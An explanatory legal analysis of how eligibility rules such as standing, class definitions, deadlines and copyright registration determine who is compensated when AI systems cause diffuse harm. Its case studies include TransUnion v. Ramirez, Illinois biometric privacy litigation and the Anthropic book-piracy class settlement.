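# How eligibility rules decide who is compensated and represented when AI causes diffuse harm

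## Diffuse harm and the steps between injury and payment

Diffuse harm falls on many people at once and is often small for each of them, late to appear, or hard to trace to one cause. Asbestos dust and price-fixing cartels both cause it. An AI system can too, because a single piece of software may make decisions about millions of people or talk to them every day. Legal systems can compensate the people hurt in several ways, from ordinary lawsuits to special funds, but all of these come with conditions, such as filing by a certain date, living in a certain region, or producing a document. These conditions, called eligibility rules, determine who may receive or share in a remedy, which is a separate question from whether the defendant did wrong.

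### Four features of diffuse harm

The loss to each person may be too small to be worth suing over. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) lists, among other AI harms, the allegation that shared pricing software let landlords coordinate rents as a cartel would. A tenant might overpay a little every month but lose less in total than a lawyer would charge. The legal scholar Smuha (2021) called this the threshold problem in *Beyond the individual*.

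The cause of an injury may be uncertain. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagined a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. A patient who gets worse after bad advice would have to separate the effect of the advice from that of the illness, and then the firm's contribution from the model developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally and leaves open whether existing liability law is adequate to address it.

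Harm may also appear late. A doctor might diagnose an eating disorder in a nineteen-year-old whose social media feed began recommending extreme diets seven years earlier. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Smuha makes a similar point about harm to society, that the gap in time obscures both the harm and its link to the AI system.

Finally, victims may not know that an AI system harmed them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, one of 559 US federal court opinions on AI reviewed in *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), the plaintiff alleges that a hiring system used by many employers was biased against applicants over 40. An applicant in that position normally sees only a rejection. Similarly, most people in the photographs that Clearview AI scraped for its face-search engine, now the subject of a class settlement, never dealt with the company.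 Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of one set of government policy documents, found no instrument in effect that gives people an AI-specific right to learn that a state agency used AI on them or to have any resulting error corrected.

A single case need not have all four features. A rent overcharge is small but fairly easy to explain once someone has the data, while a death after months of conversation with a chatbot is a severe harm that may be very hard to trace. Smuha also distinguished collective harm, the sum of what individuals suffer, from societal harm, such as the damage a biased face-recognition system does to everyone's interest in living among equals. Diffuse harm, as used here, is close to collective harm. Societal harm has no list of victims, so widening eligibility cannot repair it.

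### Eligibility and fault

Fault rules concern the defendant's conduct, such as whether a developer tested its product carefully enough, while eligibility rules concern the claimant. Suppose a biased tool rejects two applicants on the same day, and one files a complaint on time while the other files a month late. Only the applicant who filed on time has a claim, even though the company treated both the same way.

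Some rules are hard to classify as either eligibility rules or liability rules. In court, a claimant must prove causation as part of the case against the defendant. Asbestos trusts replace that proof with a list of medical criteria, which makes causation a condition of eligibility. Immunities are also hard to classify. In *Force v. Facebook*, a US appeals court held that Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, barred claims over recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. The court did not decide whether the algorithm had caused harm. This kind of immunity applies to every claimant, whereas a deadline excludes only those who file late.

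Eligibility rules still apply when compensation does not depend on fault. Tran describes the schemes that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, under which claimants had to qualify but did not have to show that a manufacturer had done wrong.

Yu and Hutson concluded that disputes over standing (the requirement that a person has suffered an injury the court recognises), jurisdiction and arbitration often end AI cases before a judge examines the harm. They did not count how often this happens, and their search found only opinions that use the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. Their finding is therefore good evidence that the pattern exists, but only weak evidence of how common it is.

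### The routes to a remedy

In an individual suit, a person sues over their own loss, pays for the lawyers and evidence, and controls the case. This works when the loss is large enough to justify the expense. Wardhaugh's *Bogeymen, Lunatics and Fanatics* quotes the American judge Richard Posner's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Suing over harm from AI costs even more. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which deals with AI tools for legal advice, points to the cost of hiring experts and obtaining documents from the provider, and notes that terms of service limit what a customer can recover.

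In a class action, a few representatives sue for everyone who fits a written description, called the class definition. *Class Action Lawsuits* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes the American procedure. A judge must first certify the class, which means checking that its members are numerous, share a common question and have representatives whose interests match theirs. In the usual suit for money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Members then receive notice and may opt out, and the result binds everyone who doesn't.

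Class actions can make small claims worth pursuing. If each person lost $30 and a suit costs $300,000, suing alone makes no sense, but 10,000 people together would break even and a million would have $30 million at stake. *The Class Action Rule* treats small harms to many people as the most compelling use of class actions. According to *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026), book authors made much the same argument in the suit over pirated books that the AI company Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Class certification is harder when each person's experience of a system differs. Yu and Hutson give this as one likely reason why discrimination makes up about 15% of recorded AI incidents but under 5% of the court opinions they studied.

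An opt-in collective action covers only the people who sign up. Wardhaugh traces the European preference for it to a tradition that each person should control their own litigation. Opt-out actions, which include people unless they withdraw, can cover far more people than would sign up. Britain allows them in competition cases, and *Class Act* (2025), a report by the IEA, a free-market think tank critical of the system, counted 655 million claimants in pending cases, about ten for every resident.

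A mass tort is a large set of injury claims from one product or event, in which each claimant's injury differs. American federal courts usually gather such claims into multidistrict litigation, where one judge handles the pretrial stages but the suits remain separate and each plaintiff can refuse a settlement. One such proceeding, over asbestos, dealt with more than 100,000 claims, according to *MDL Myths*. In 1997, the Supreme Court rejected an attempt to settle asbestos claims through a class action in *Amchem v. Windsor*. *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts* explains that the victims were too varied a group and that people who had not yet fallen ill had no assurance of fair representation.

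A bankruptcy trust takes over a company's injury liabilities and money to pay them. The US Government Accountability Office's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) counted 60 asbestos trusts set up since 1988 with about $37 billion. By 2010 they had paid some 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, an average of about $5,300 each. Bankruptcy can pull every claimant into one proceeding, cut off future claims and bind people who object. *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts* accepts these powers when a company cannot pay everyone in full, but argues that when a company can, they mostly strengthen the defendant's bargaining position.

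A compensation fund is a pool of money that an administrator, not a court, pays out under set criteria. In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) proposed a state-backed fund for AI harm, modelled on vaccine injury programmes, that would pay without proof of fault. Tran's later paper raises the main objection to public backing, which is that taxpayers would bear the losses while AI companies kept the profits.

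When a regulator or attorney general sues, no victim has to notice the injury or sign anything. *Dispersed Losses in Tort Law* compares public enforcement to grouping private claims. The comparison is weaker when it comes to payment, since fines generally go to the authorities rather than to victims, as did the $5 billion that the US Federal Trade Commission obtained from Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

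Several kinds of lawsuit can proceed at once. American litigation over social media includes about 10,000 individual injury cases, nearly 800 suits by school districts, and actions by attorneys general from more than 41 states, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*.

### From injury to payment

Whatever the route, a harmed person has to get through most of the following steps, though not always in this order.

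1. Recognised injury: the loss must be of a kind that the law counts. US federal courts award damages only for a "concrete injury", and a risk that has not yet hurt anyone is rarely enough.
2. Registration or class membership: the person must hold some formal status, such as a registered right, or fit the class definition.
3. Place: the court must have power over the defendant, and the person must live or have suffered the injury somewhere that the law or settlement covers.
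4. Time: the events must fall within the covered period, and the claim must arrive before the deadline.
5. Notice: the person must hear of the remedy early enough to act.
6. Claim and proof: the person must complete the form and supply evidence, perhaps a payslip, a chat log or a diagnosis.
7. Payment: the money must reach a current address or account, after lawyers' fees and any reduction because the fund is short.

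Losses at these steps compound. If each step keeps a share r of the people who reach it, the share left after n steps is r to the power n. If each step keeps 70%, 24% of people remain after four steps and 8% after seven. Even if each step keeps 90%, only 48% remain after seven.

Differences between groups also grow with each step. Suppose office workers pass each of four steps 90% of the time and casual workers 60% of the time, because casual workers move house more often and keep fewer records. Then 66% of the office workers and 13% of the casual workers receive money, so a ratio of 1.5 to 1 at each step becomes about 5 to 1 overall.

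Multiplying the pass rates for each step gives the share of victims who complete them all only if each rate is measured among people who passed the previous step. If 70% of victims receive notice and 70% have the right documents, 49% have both when the two are unrelated. If the same 30% lack both, the share is 70%, and if no one lacks both, it is 40%. Published rates for single steps therefore cannot simply be multiplied together.

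Figures for AI are scarce. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, coded 1,060 publicly reported AI incidents and found lawsuits in 16.6%, some form of remedy in 15% and compensation in 6.13%, or 65 incidents. Their category of remedy includes fines, so only the compensation figure measures payment to the people harmed. All three figures are shares of incidents, not victims, and they are not successive stages, because some companies paid without a lawsuit. The data come mainly from news reports, which may miss private payments, and cover a period that ended before many of the lawsuits did. Still, compensation was uncommon even among harms visible enough to attract news coverage.

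### Where people end up

A class settlement contains a release, in which members give up their right to sue over the matter. A person may or may not receive money and, separately, may or may not be bound by a release, so there are four possible outcomes. For example, a hiring tool might wrongly reject 100,000 applicants, and the employer might settle a class action covering 60,000 of them, of whom 1,000 opt out.

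| Outcome | How a person gets there | Applicants (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and bound by the release | Belongs to the class and files a valid claim | 12,000 |
| Unpaid but still free to sue | Opts out or falls outside the class, with a loss and evidence that can support a suit | 500 |
| Bound and unpaid | Belongs to the class, does not opt out, files no valid claim | 47,000 |
| Free to sue in theory but with no usable claim | Opts out or falls outside the class, but the loss is too small, the proof is missing or the deadline has passed | 40,500 |

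The employer could truthfully report that 20% of the people covered by the settlement got paid, but they make up 12% of everyone the tool harmed.

The two largest groups both receive nothing. Applicants outside the class might still benefit if a journalist obtains the tool's test results or a legislature reopens the deadline, but applicants bound by the release generally will not. Defendants pay extra for this finality, which matters most for harm that appears late, when people give up a claim before they know what it is worth.

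The freedom to sue has little value for people with small losses, because a $30 claim is no more worth bringing after opting out than before. Yu and Hutson make the general point that people may not be able to use their legal rights in practice. Whether a claim is worth bringing also depends on its cost, so a cheap complaints procedure or insurance for legal fees could help more people bring claims without changing their legal rights.

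### Leaving out the harmed, paying the unharmed

An eligibility rule can exclude people the defendant harmed or pay people the defendant did not harm. Tightening a rule usually reduces wrongful payments but excludes more people who were harmed. *Unlocking the Code*, which argues for resolving mass torts through bankruptcy, says that asbestos trusts paid claims without rigorous checks, at the expense of future claimants. The GAO totals do not show whether this is true, because they record how much the trusts paid but not how many recipients were ill from asbestos.

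When the money is fixed, a lenient standard of proof reaches more victims but reduces each payment. Suppose a fund has $10 million to divide equally and 10,000 people were harmed. A strict demand for documents admits 4,000 of them and 100 people who suffered no harm, and each receives about $2,440. A lenient rule admits 9,500 harmed people and 2,000 others, and each receives about $870. The strict rule sends about 98% of the money to people who were harmed, compared with 83% under the lenient rule, but leaves 6,000 victims with nothing. Which rule is better depends on whether the fund is judged by the accuracy of its payments or by the number of victims it reaches.

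For some AI harms, no document could show who was injured and who was not. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 10,000 older applicants, and statistics show that 2,000 of them would have got through without its bias, but nobody can tell which 2,000. Paying everyone in full would compensate 8,000 people whom the bias did not harm, while paying only those who can prove their case would probably mean paying no one. If each applicant received a fifth of the loss from a wrongful rejection, the employer would pay for exactly the harm it did, but the 2,000 people it harmed would each recover only a fifth of their loss.

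## Which injuries the law recognises

A US federal court will not consider whether a defendant did wrong unless the person suing has standing. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) describes a three-part test: the person must have an injury that is real, their own, and either present or imminent; the defendant must probably have caused it; and a court must be able to do something about it. The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to "cases" and "controversies", so Congress cannot repeal it. The deciding question is often whether an injury is real enough, or "concrete" in legal terms.

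### The stored files in TransUnion v. Ramirez

A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after a credit check flagged him as a possible match for someone on a US Treasury list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to take reasonable care over accuracy. The lower courts found that every class member had standing, and the award came to about $40 million, or nearly $4,900 each.

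In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It allowed recovery for inaccurate files only for the 1,853 class members whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors during the seven months in question. The other 6,332 members (77% of the class) had the same kind of alert and got nothing.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress can create a right to sue but cannot turn a harmless violation into a real injury. The injury must closely resemble a harm that English and American courts have traditionally recognised. For a false alert, the closest match was damage to reputation, which requires that somebody else receive the statement. Kavanaugh compared an alert that never left TransUnion's files to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. He also argued on constitutional grounds that if people with no injury of their own could sue,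 private plaintiffs would be enforcing federal law for the public, which is the executive branch's job.

The plaintiffs argued that the stored alerts had put everyone at risk, since a lender might ask for a report at any time. The majority held that a risk that never comes about is not enough for a concrete injury (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2021). Kavanaugh added that many of the 6,332 "would first learn that they were 'injured' when they received a check". Judge Sidney Thomas (2026) later quoted this line in an appeals court case, *Healy v. Milliman, Inc*. On a second claim, about the confusing format of TransUnion's letters, only Ramirez could recover, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that any other class member had opened them.

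Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three colleagues, argued in dissent that historically a person could sue over the breach of a duty owed to them personally without proving any further loss, much as a landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage. Only someone suing over a duty to the whole community had to show special harm. TransUnion owed each of the 8,185 people a duty to take care with their own file. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that an injury must be concrete but thought this one was. She asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. Howe (2021) noted in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that Kagan expected to reach the same result as Thomas in all but highly unusual cases.

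Kagan's question matters for AI systems that score or label people long before anyone acts on the result. Under the majority's rule, a falsely labelled person cannot seek damages until someone else sees the label, and then has to find out that this has happened.

### Classes with uninjured members

The majority left open whether every member of a class must have standing when a judge certifies it, and the Court took up that question in Labcorp v. Davis. Labcorp, a medical testing company, had installed touchscreen check-in kiosks that blind patients could not use without help. Blind Californians sued under a state law that sets minimum damages of $4,000 per violation. Labcorp objected that the class included patients who would never have used a kiosk because they preferred the front desk. In June 2025 the Court dismissed the case in one sentence. Howe's *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification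 standards* traces the dismissal to the trial judge's approval of two different class definitions.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented alone in the Supreme Court's *Laboratory Corp. of America Holdings v. Davis* (2025). He would have barred any damages class that mixes injured and uninjured people, because common questions do not outweigh individual ones in such a class. He also warned that inflated classes force companies into settlements, with the costs passed on to consumers and workers. In Labcorp's case, the potential damages reached about $500 million a year. Judge Richard Posner had taken the opposite view in *Kohen v. PIMCO* (2009), reasoning that a class will almost inevitably include some uninjured people because nobody knows all the facts about every member at the start of a case.

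Eleven days after dismissing Labcorp, the justices declined to decide the question in an insurance case, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wants a strict rule, had asked them to. They declined again in March 2026, in a case against the drug maker Takeda in which the Chamber had also filed a brief. The appeals courts remain divided. The table follows the supermarket company Kroger's request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Kroger has an interest in making the split look deep, and its lawyers describe some of the courts' positions as tentative.

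| Rule for certifying a damages class | Federal appeals courts | How it works in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Every member must have standing | Second, Eighth | The class definition has to exclude anyone without an injury |
| Only a few members may lack an injury | First, D.C., Third, apparently Fourth | The First Circuit rejected a class with about 10% uninjured, the D.C. Circuit one with nearly 13% |
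| Many may lack an injury | Seventh, Ninth, Tenth, apparently Eleventh | The court can remove uninjured members later |

Kroger's case involves very small sums. Its Fred Meyer stores charged a 10-cent bottle deposit on orange juice cartons that did not qualify for one, and the plaintiffs want $200 for each 10 cents. The stores had refunded at least 1,275 deposits, 11.6% of the total, which implies about 11,000 deposits in all. Customers therefore paid roughly $1,100, and the claims could come to $2.2 million. The stores kept no record of who received the refunds. The Ninth Circuit approved the class in May 2026. The Supreme Court's docket for *The Kroger Co., dba Fred Meyer, Inc., Petitioner v. Elisha Solano* (2026) lists December 4, 2026 as the plaintiffs' deadline to respond to the petition.

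Even in the Ninth Circuit, uninjured members cannot remain in a class until the end of a case. Healy v. Milliman concerned the reports on applicants' medical histories that Milliman sells to life insurers. Its automated system sometimes accepts records whose names or other details only roughly match the applicant's. James Healy, who was healthy, was turned down for life insurance after his report included another person's liver disease and diabetes. He tried to identify others in his position by pointing to 311,226 reports that contained both a mismatched social security number and at least one warning flag. Milliman replied that a mismatched number might belong to the main policyholder while the medical details were the applicant's own. The trial judge sided with Milliman, adding that two digits might have been swapped.

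Judge Thomas held that once a judge certifies a damages class, the plaintiffs need evidence that every member was injured before the case can go to trial. But the evidence can be indirect, and a mismatched number might be enough for a jury to infer that a record was wrong. Thomas sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether it was enough. The trial judge had demanded direct evidence, which might have meant checking hundreds of thousands of medical files one by one.

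The timing of a settlement therefore affects who gets paid, because people whom a trial would exclude can collect if the defendant settles early. Thomas noted that allegations of injury across the class had been enough in an earlier suit over the performance of Apple devices, which settled before certification.

### Illinois and violations that count as injuries

Article III binds only federal courts. As Justice Thomas pointed out in a footnote, people without federal standing may still be able to sue in state court, so a state legislature can treat a violation of its law as an injury in itself.

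Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to tell people in writing, and get their written consent, before collecting their fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of their face geometry. Any "aggrieved" person can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or their actual losses if those are higher.

In Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court decided who counts as "aggrieved" under the state's biometric privacy law. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written notice or consent, and his mother sued without alleging that anyone had misused it. The court unanimously let the case proceed. It reasoned that the legislature had given people control over such data before any misuse because a thumbprint, unlike a social security number, cannot be changed.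 The court said that a company that skips the consent rules takes that control away, and that making people wait for a provable loss would defeat the statute's purpose.

When a violation alone is enough to sue, the amount at stake depends on how courts count violations. In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), the same court held by four votes to three that a company commits a new violation with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned their fingerprints to see their pay records, put its possible liability at more than $17 billion. A worker who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days would have had 500 claims, worth up to $500,000 at the lower rate. In August 2024 the legislature amended the act so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method allow only one recovery, which cuts that worker's claim to $1,000. The amendment left Rosenbach in place, so it did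 not reduce the number of people who can sue.

The Illinois rule can lead a defendant to argue that the plaintiffs were injured. In Thornley v. Clearview AI (2021), Illinois residents sued in state court over Clearview's profits from their face data, and deliberately limited their class to people with no injury beyond the violation. Clearview wanted the case in federal court, so it had to argue that the plaintiffs had suffered a real injury. The federal appeals court disagreed and returned the case to state court.

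### Four hard cases

Suppose a company copies a woman's photograph from a website and stores a numerical description of her face, but no customer ever searches for her. Under Illinois law, she is injured as soon as the company collects the data without her consent. In federal court, the answer depends on which traditional harm the judge compares hers to. If the judge chooses defamation, she has no injury under TransUnion, because nobody else saw the description. If the judge chooses intrusion into private life, she can be injured even if nobody else sees it. The Ninth Circuit took this second view of Facebook's face templates in Patel v. Facebook (2019), but that ruling came before TransUnion, and the comparison with intrusion is weaker for photographs that anyone could see online. European data protection law falls between the two American positions. In Österreichische Post (2023), the EU's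 Court of Justice held that a person must have suffered harm from a breach to be compensated, but that the harm need not be serious.

A hiring tool may give an unfairly low score to a job applicant whom the employer would have rejected anyway. US courts have long treated the injury in such cases as the loss of an equal chance to compete, not the loss of the job. If the applicant plans to apply again, he can therefore seek an order against the tool whatever his qualifications, as Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025). Lin added that qualifications could affect a claim for damages. Under a theory of lost chance, an applicant's damages would depend on his odds of getting the job. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld an award of £100 to a woman who missed the last round of a contest in which 12 of 50 finalists would win,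 although nobody could say whether she would have been one of them. An applicant who was certain to be rejected would get nothing under this theory.

Damages for unequal treatment alone may become harder to win. In January 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported Cleveland's request that the Supreme Court decide whether a damages class may include people whose only injury is the unequal effect of a race-neutral policy. A ruling against such classes could affect suits over hiring software that never considers race directly but still disadvantages some groups.

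It is harder to get compensation for a raised risk of harm. For example, a teenager's video feed might push extreme diets at her and make her more likely to develop an eating disorder, though she is not ill. Under TransUnion, she could seek an order to change the feed if the danger were imminent and substantial, but she could not claim damages for the risk alone. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) highlighted this limit's effect on class actions. The Court did not decide whether distress at knowing of a risk would be enough to claim damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but does not list raised risk as a form of damage.

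American states differ on whether people can recover the cost of medical monitoring before they fall ill. West Virginia's highest court allowed this for people exposed to toxic substances in Bower v. Westinghouse (1999), while Michigan's refused in Henry v. Dow Chemical (2005) to allow such claims without a present physical injury. To extend the West Virginia approach to a video feed, a user would need evidence that the feed had significantly raised her risk of illness and that early screening helps.

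The last case is a town where fabricated videos and unreliable chatbot answers have made it harder for everyone to learn the truth about a local election. A candidate defamed by a video can sue, but an ordinary voter has little legal basis for a claim. In FEC v. Akins (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that a statute required a political group to disclose, even though millions of others lacked it too. A law requiring labels on AI-generated political videos might therefore give a voter standing to sue over a missing label. Because TransUnion narrowed such claims, the voter would need to show that the missing label had mattered. Without a labelling law, the voter would have to claim a general interest in reliable information. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Court rejected a similar argument from social media users who said that government pressure on platforms had deprived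 them of other people's posts, because it would have allowed almost any user to sue.

Public nuisance, an old claim for interference with rights that everyone shares, fits the town's injury better. Private people can ordinarily recover damages for it only if they suffered harm different in kind from everyone else's, but an attorney general can sue without having suffered harm.

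## Registration before the harm: the Anthropic book settlement

People can suffer an injury that courts recognise and still not qualify for a remedy because they lack a formal status it requires. In American copyright law, that status is registration. Writers own the copyright in a book as soon as they write it. To register it, they or their publisher send the US Copyright Office an application, a fee and a copy of the book. Registration is optional, but the Copyright Act gives registered owners several advantages.

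The owner of an American work cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has acted on an application to register it. This obstacle is fairly mild, because the owner can apply after discovering the infringement. If the owner registers within five years of publication, courts also presume that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are true, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

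The largest advantage of registering early is financial. Owners who register before the infringement begins, or within three months of first publication, can claim statutory damages, which are set by law and require no proof of loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully, or as little as $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the copying was lawful. These owners can also ask the court to make the infringer pay their legal fees. Owners who register later can recover only their actual loss and the infringer's profit from their work.

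### How the class came to cover only registered books

In 2024, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded about five million files from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and about two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that copying books to train AI models was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. He ruled that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not.

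The pirated copies became the basis of the class action. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup defined the class as everyone who owned the right to reproduce a book that Anthropic took from the two libraries, provided the book had an ISBN or an ASIN and had been registered within five years of publication. The book also had to have been registered "before being downloaded by Anthropic, or within three months of publication".

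An ISBN is a number that publishers have put on books since 1970, with a different one for each edition. Some self-published e-books instead carry an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. These numbers let the lawyers match each pirated file to a particular book and each book to its registration. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues that listed ISBNs, and its staff used them to sort the collection. Requiring one of these numbers excludes journal articles and older books that no publisher has reissued since 1970.

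The five-year condition comes from the presumption of validity. Without that presumption, the lawyers might have had to prove for each book that the copyright was valid and who had first owned it.

The last condition ensured that every class member could claim statutory damages. Alsup thought this would avoid a conflict of interest, since owners who could claim only their actual losses might want a different settlement from owners who could claim statutory damages. The condition also gave the class bargaining power, because statutory damages for the 482,460 books in the settlement could have run from about $362 million at $750 each to about $72 billion at $150,000 each. Adding books whose owners could prove only a few dollars of loss would have meant paying many more people without putting much more pressure on Anthropic.

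The table applies the conditions to six invented books, all with ISBNs.

| Published | Registered | Downloaded | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | April 2020 | June 2021 | Yes |
| March 2020 | August 2021 | June 2021 | No, registered two months after the download |
| March 2020 | August 2021 | July 2022 | Yes |
| May 2021 | July 2021 | June 2021 | Yes, registered within three months of publication |
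| 2005 | 2015 | June 2021 | No, registered ten years after publication |
| 2018 | Never | June 2021 | No |

The second and third books differ only in which pirate library Anthropic took them from. The owner of the fifth could still claim statutory damages in a separate suit, because the book was registered before the download. That book is excluded from the class only because the lawyers wanted every book in the class to have the presumption of validity.

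Registration did not help owners whose books appeared only in Books3, a collection of 196,640 files that Anthropic downloaded in early 2021. Those files came with little more than a filename, sometimes a single word such as "math". Alsup refused to certify a class for these owners because the plaintiffs had no workable way to identify the books, and waiting for one would have hurt the owners of the books in the other two libraries.

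### Counting the books

The parties agreed on the $1.5 billion settlement in August 2025. The class lawyers drew up a Works List, and Alsup added a sentence to the class definition limiting the class to books on the list. His *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) explains that the list would prevent later arguments over which claims the settlement had ended. A book that met every other condition but was missing from the list was therefore outside the class. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) argues that few such books existed. The price covered up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more and ended the claims over them at no extra cost, but it added none. This is fairly good evidence that the list was close to complete under Alsup's conditions.

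According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*, the lawyers started from about seven million files. The 482,460 works on the list equal about 7% of that number, but many files were duplicates, so the share of distinct books that met the conditions is higher. Neither side had counted the duplicates when Alsup certified the class, although Anthropic had based one damages estimate on five million distinct works. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* reported a later breakdown of roughly three million duplicates, 2.5 million works in other languages and 1.5 million in English. On those figures, the list covers about 12% of the distinct works, and about a third of the English ones if nearly all the listed books are in English.

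Even 12% is a poor measure of how many owners lost out. Some of the remaining files were probably too old to be in copyright. Others were foreign editions, which the lawyers removed, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. An owner who lost a payment for a foreign edition may have received one for the American edition.

Authors also had trouble finding out whether Anthropic had copied their books. Many searched a database of LibGen's contents that *The Atlantic* published in 2025. In Literary Hub's *On Feeling Left Out of the Anthropic Settlement*, one author describes finding a book in the database that was not on the Works List. The book came out in March 2022, nine months after Anthropic's LibGen download, so Anthropic could only have taken it from the other library.

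Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners had claimed 440,490 works by April 16, or 91.3% of the listed works, and 350 valid, timely opt-outs covered another 1,802. The owners of the remaining 40,000 or so works gave up their legal claims and stand to receive nothing.

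The registration rule excluded many books, but it made the process much easier for the remaining owners, which helps explain the high response. The Copyright Office's records gave the lawyers names to start from, and the lawyers found an address for at least one possible owner of 99.98% of the listed works. Anthropic also agreed not to dispute that the listed works met the conditions, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights.

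The 91.3% is the share of works claimed, and the share of authors who get paid could be quite different. An author with ten listed books counts ten times. A book counts as claimed if only its publisher files a claim, even if nobody can reach the author and the author's share is lost. Large publishers probably account for much of the final figure. Eleven days before the deadline, owners had claimed only about 55% of the works, and the class lawyers said they were still waiting for some of the largest class members. Bloomsbury alone has 14,087 titles on the list.

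The novelist Courtney Milan estimates that each claimed work will receive about $3,127, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams. She subtracts about $122 million in lawyers' fees, expenses and awards to the named plaintiffs from the $1.5 billion settlement, then divides the rest by the number of claimed works. Interest on the fund would raise the figure slightly. For most trade books, the author and publisher will split the money equally, leaving the author about $1,560.

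### The objections

Martínez-Olguín received 54 objections and comments, many asking her to widen the class. Some authors argued that independent writers and small publishers often do not register. Others had contracts that required the publisher to register, but the publisher had not. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, also objected. The class lawyers grouped their objections with complaints that the rule was unfair to foreign authors, whose copyrights do not depend on registration. Some authors had used a group registration, which covers several works in one filing, and found those books missing from the list. This may be because the list identified each work by its own registration number, but the order does not explain the treatment of group registrations.

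Alsup's class definition also excluded the staff of federal agencies, whether or not their books were registered. Amy Schapiro, an author, asked for an exception for people whose government job had nothing to do with their book. The class lawyers replied that they had never requested this exclusion and that Alsup might not have meant it to be so broad, but that they could not change the definition.

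Martínez-Olguín rejected all these objections for three reasons. People outside the class have no standing to object to its settlement. Their claims are "preserved and unaffected", because only owners of listed works gave up any claims. And the registration rule was meant to give every class member the same presumption of validity and right to statutory damages.

The class lawyers even argued that the objections counted in the settlement's favour, because they showed that people were eager to join it. The lawyers may well have been right that the deal was good for class members, but that is a separate question from whether the class should have been wider.

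People excluded from a class have the strongest reason to challenge its definition, but the rule on standing prevents them from challenging the resulting settlement. Lea Bishop, a law professor, asked to argue at the final hearing that the settlement unlawfully excluded foreign and unregistered authors. The judge refused because Bishop was not a class member, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Anthropic would also have had to agree to a wider class. Under the settlement, it had to pay $3,000 for each work above 500,000, so adding a million unregistered works on the same terms would have cost it nearly $3 billion more.

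### What a surviving claim is worth

The excluded owners can still sue Anthropic over the same downloads, but what they can win depends on registration.

| Owner | Must register before suing? | Money available per work | Can recover lawyers' fees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class member with a listed book | Has given up the claim | About $3,127, often shared with a publisher | Not applicable |
| Opted out with a listed book | Already registered | $200 to $150,000 | Yes |
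| Unregistered American book | Yes | Actual loss, plus profits traceable to the book | No |
| Unregistered foreign book | No | Actual loss, plus profits traceable to the book | No |

For most unregistered owners, the actual loss is probably tiny. At a hearing in September 2025, Alsup pointed out that Anthropic could lawfully have bought a second-hand book for $1 and scanned it, so damages might come to "$1 or $5 or $10". The statutory minimum of $200 protected owners in the class from such a low award, but unregistered owners have no minimum. Filing a federal lawsuit would also cost them $405 before they pay a lawyer.

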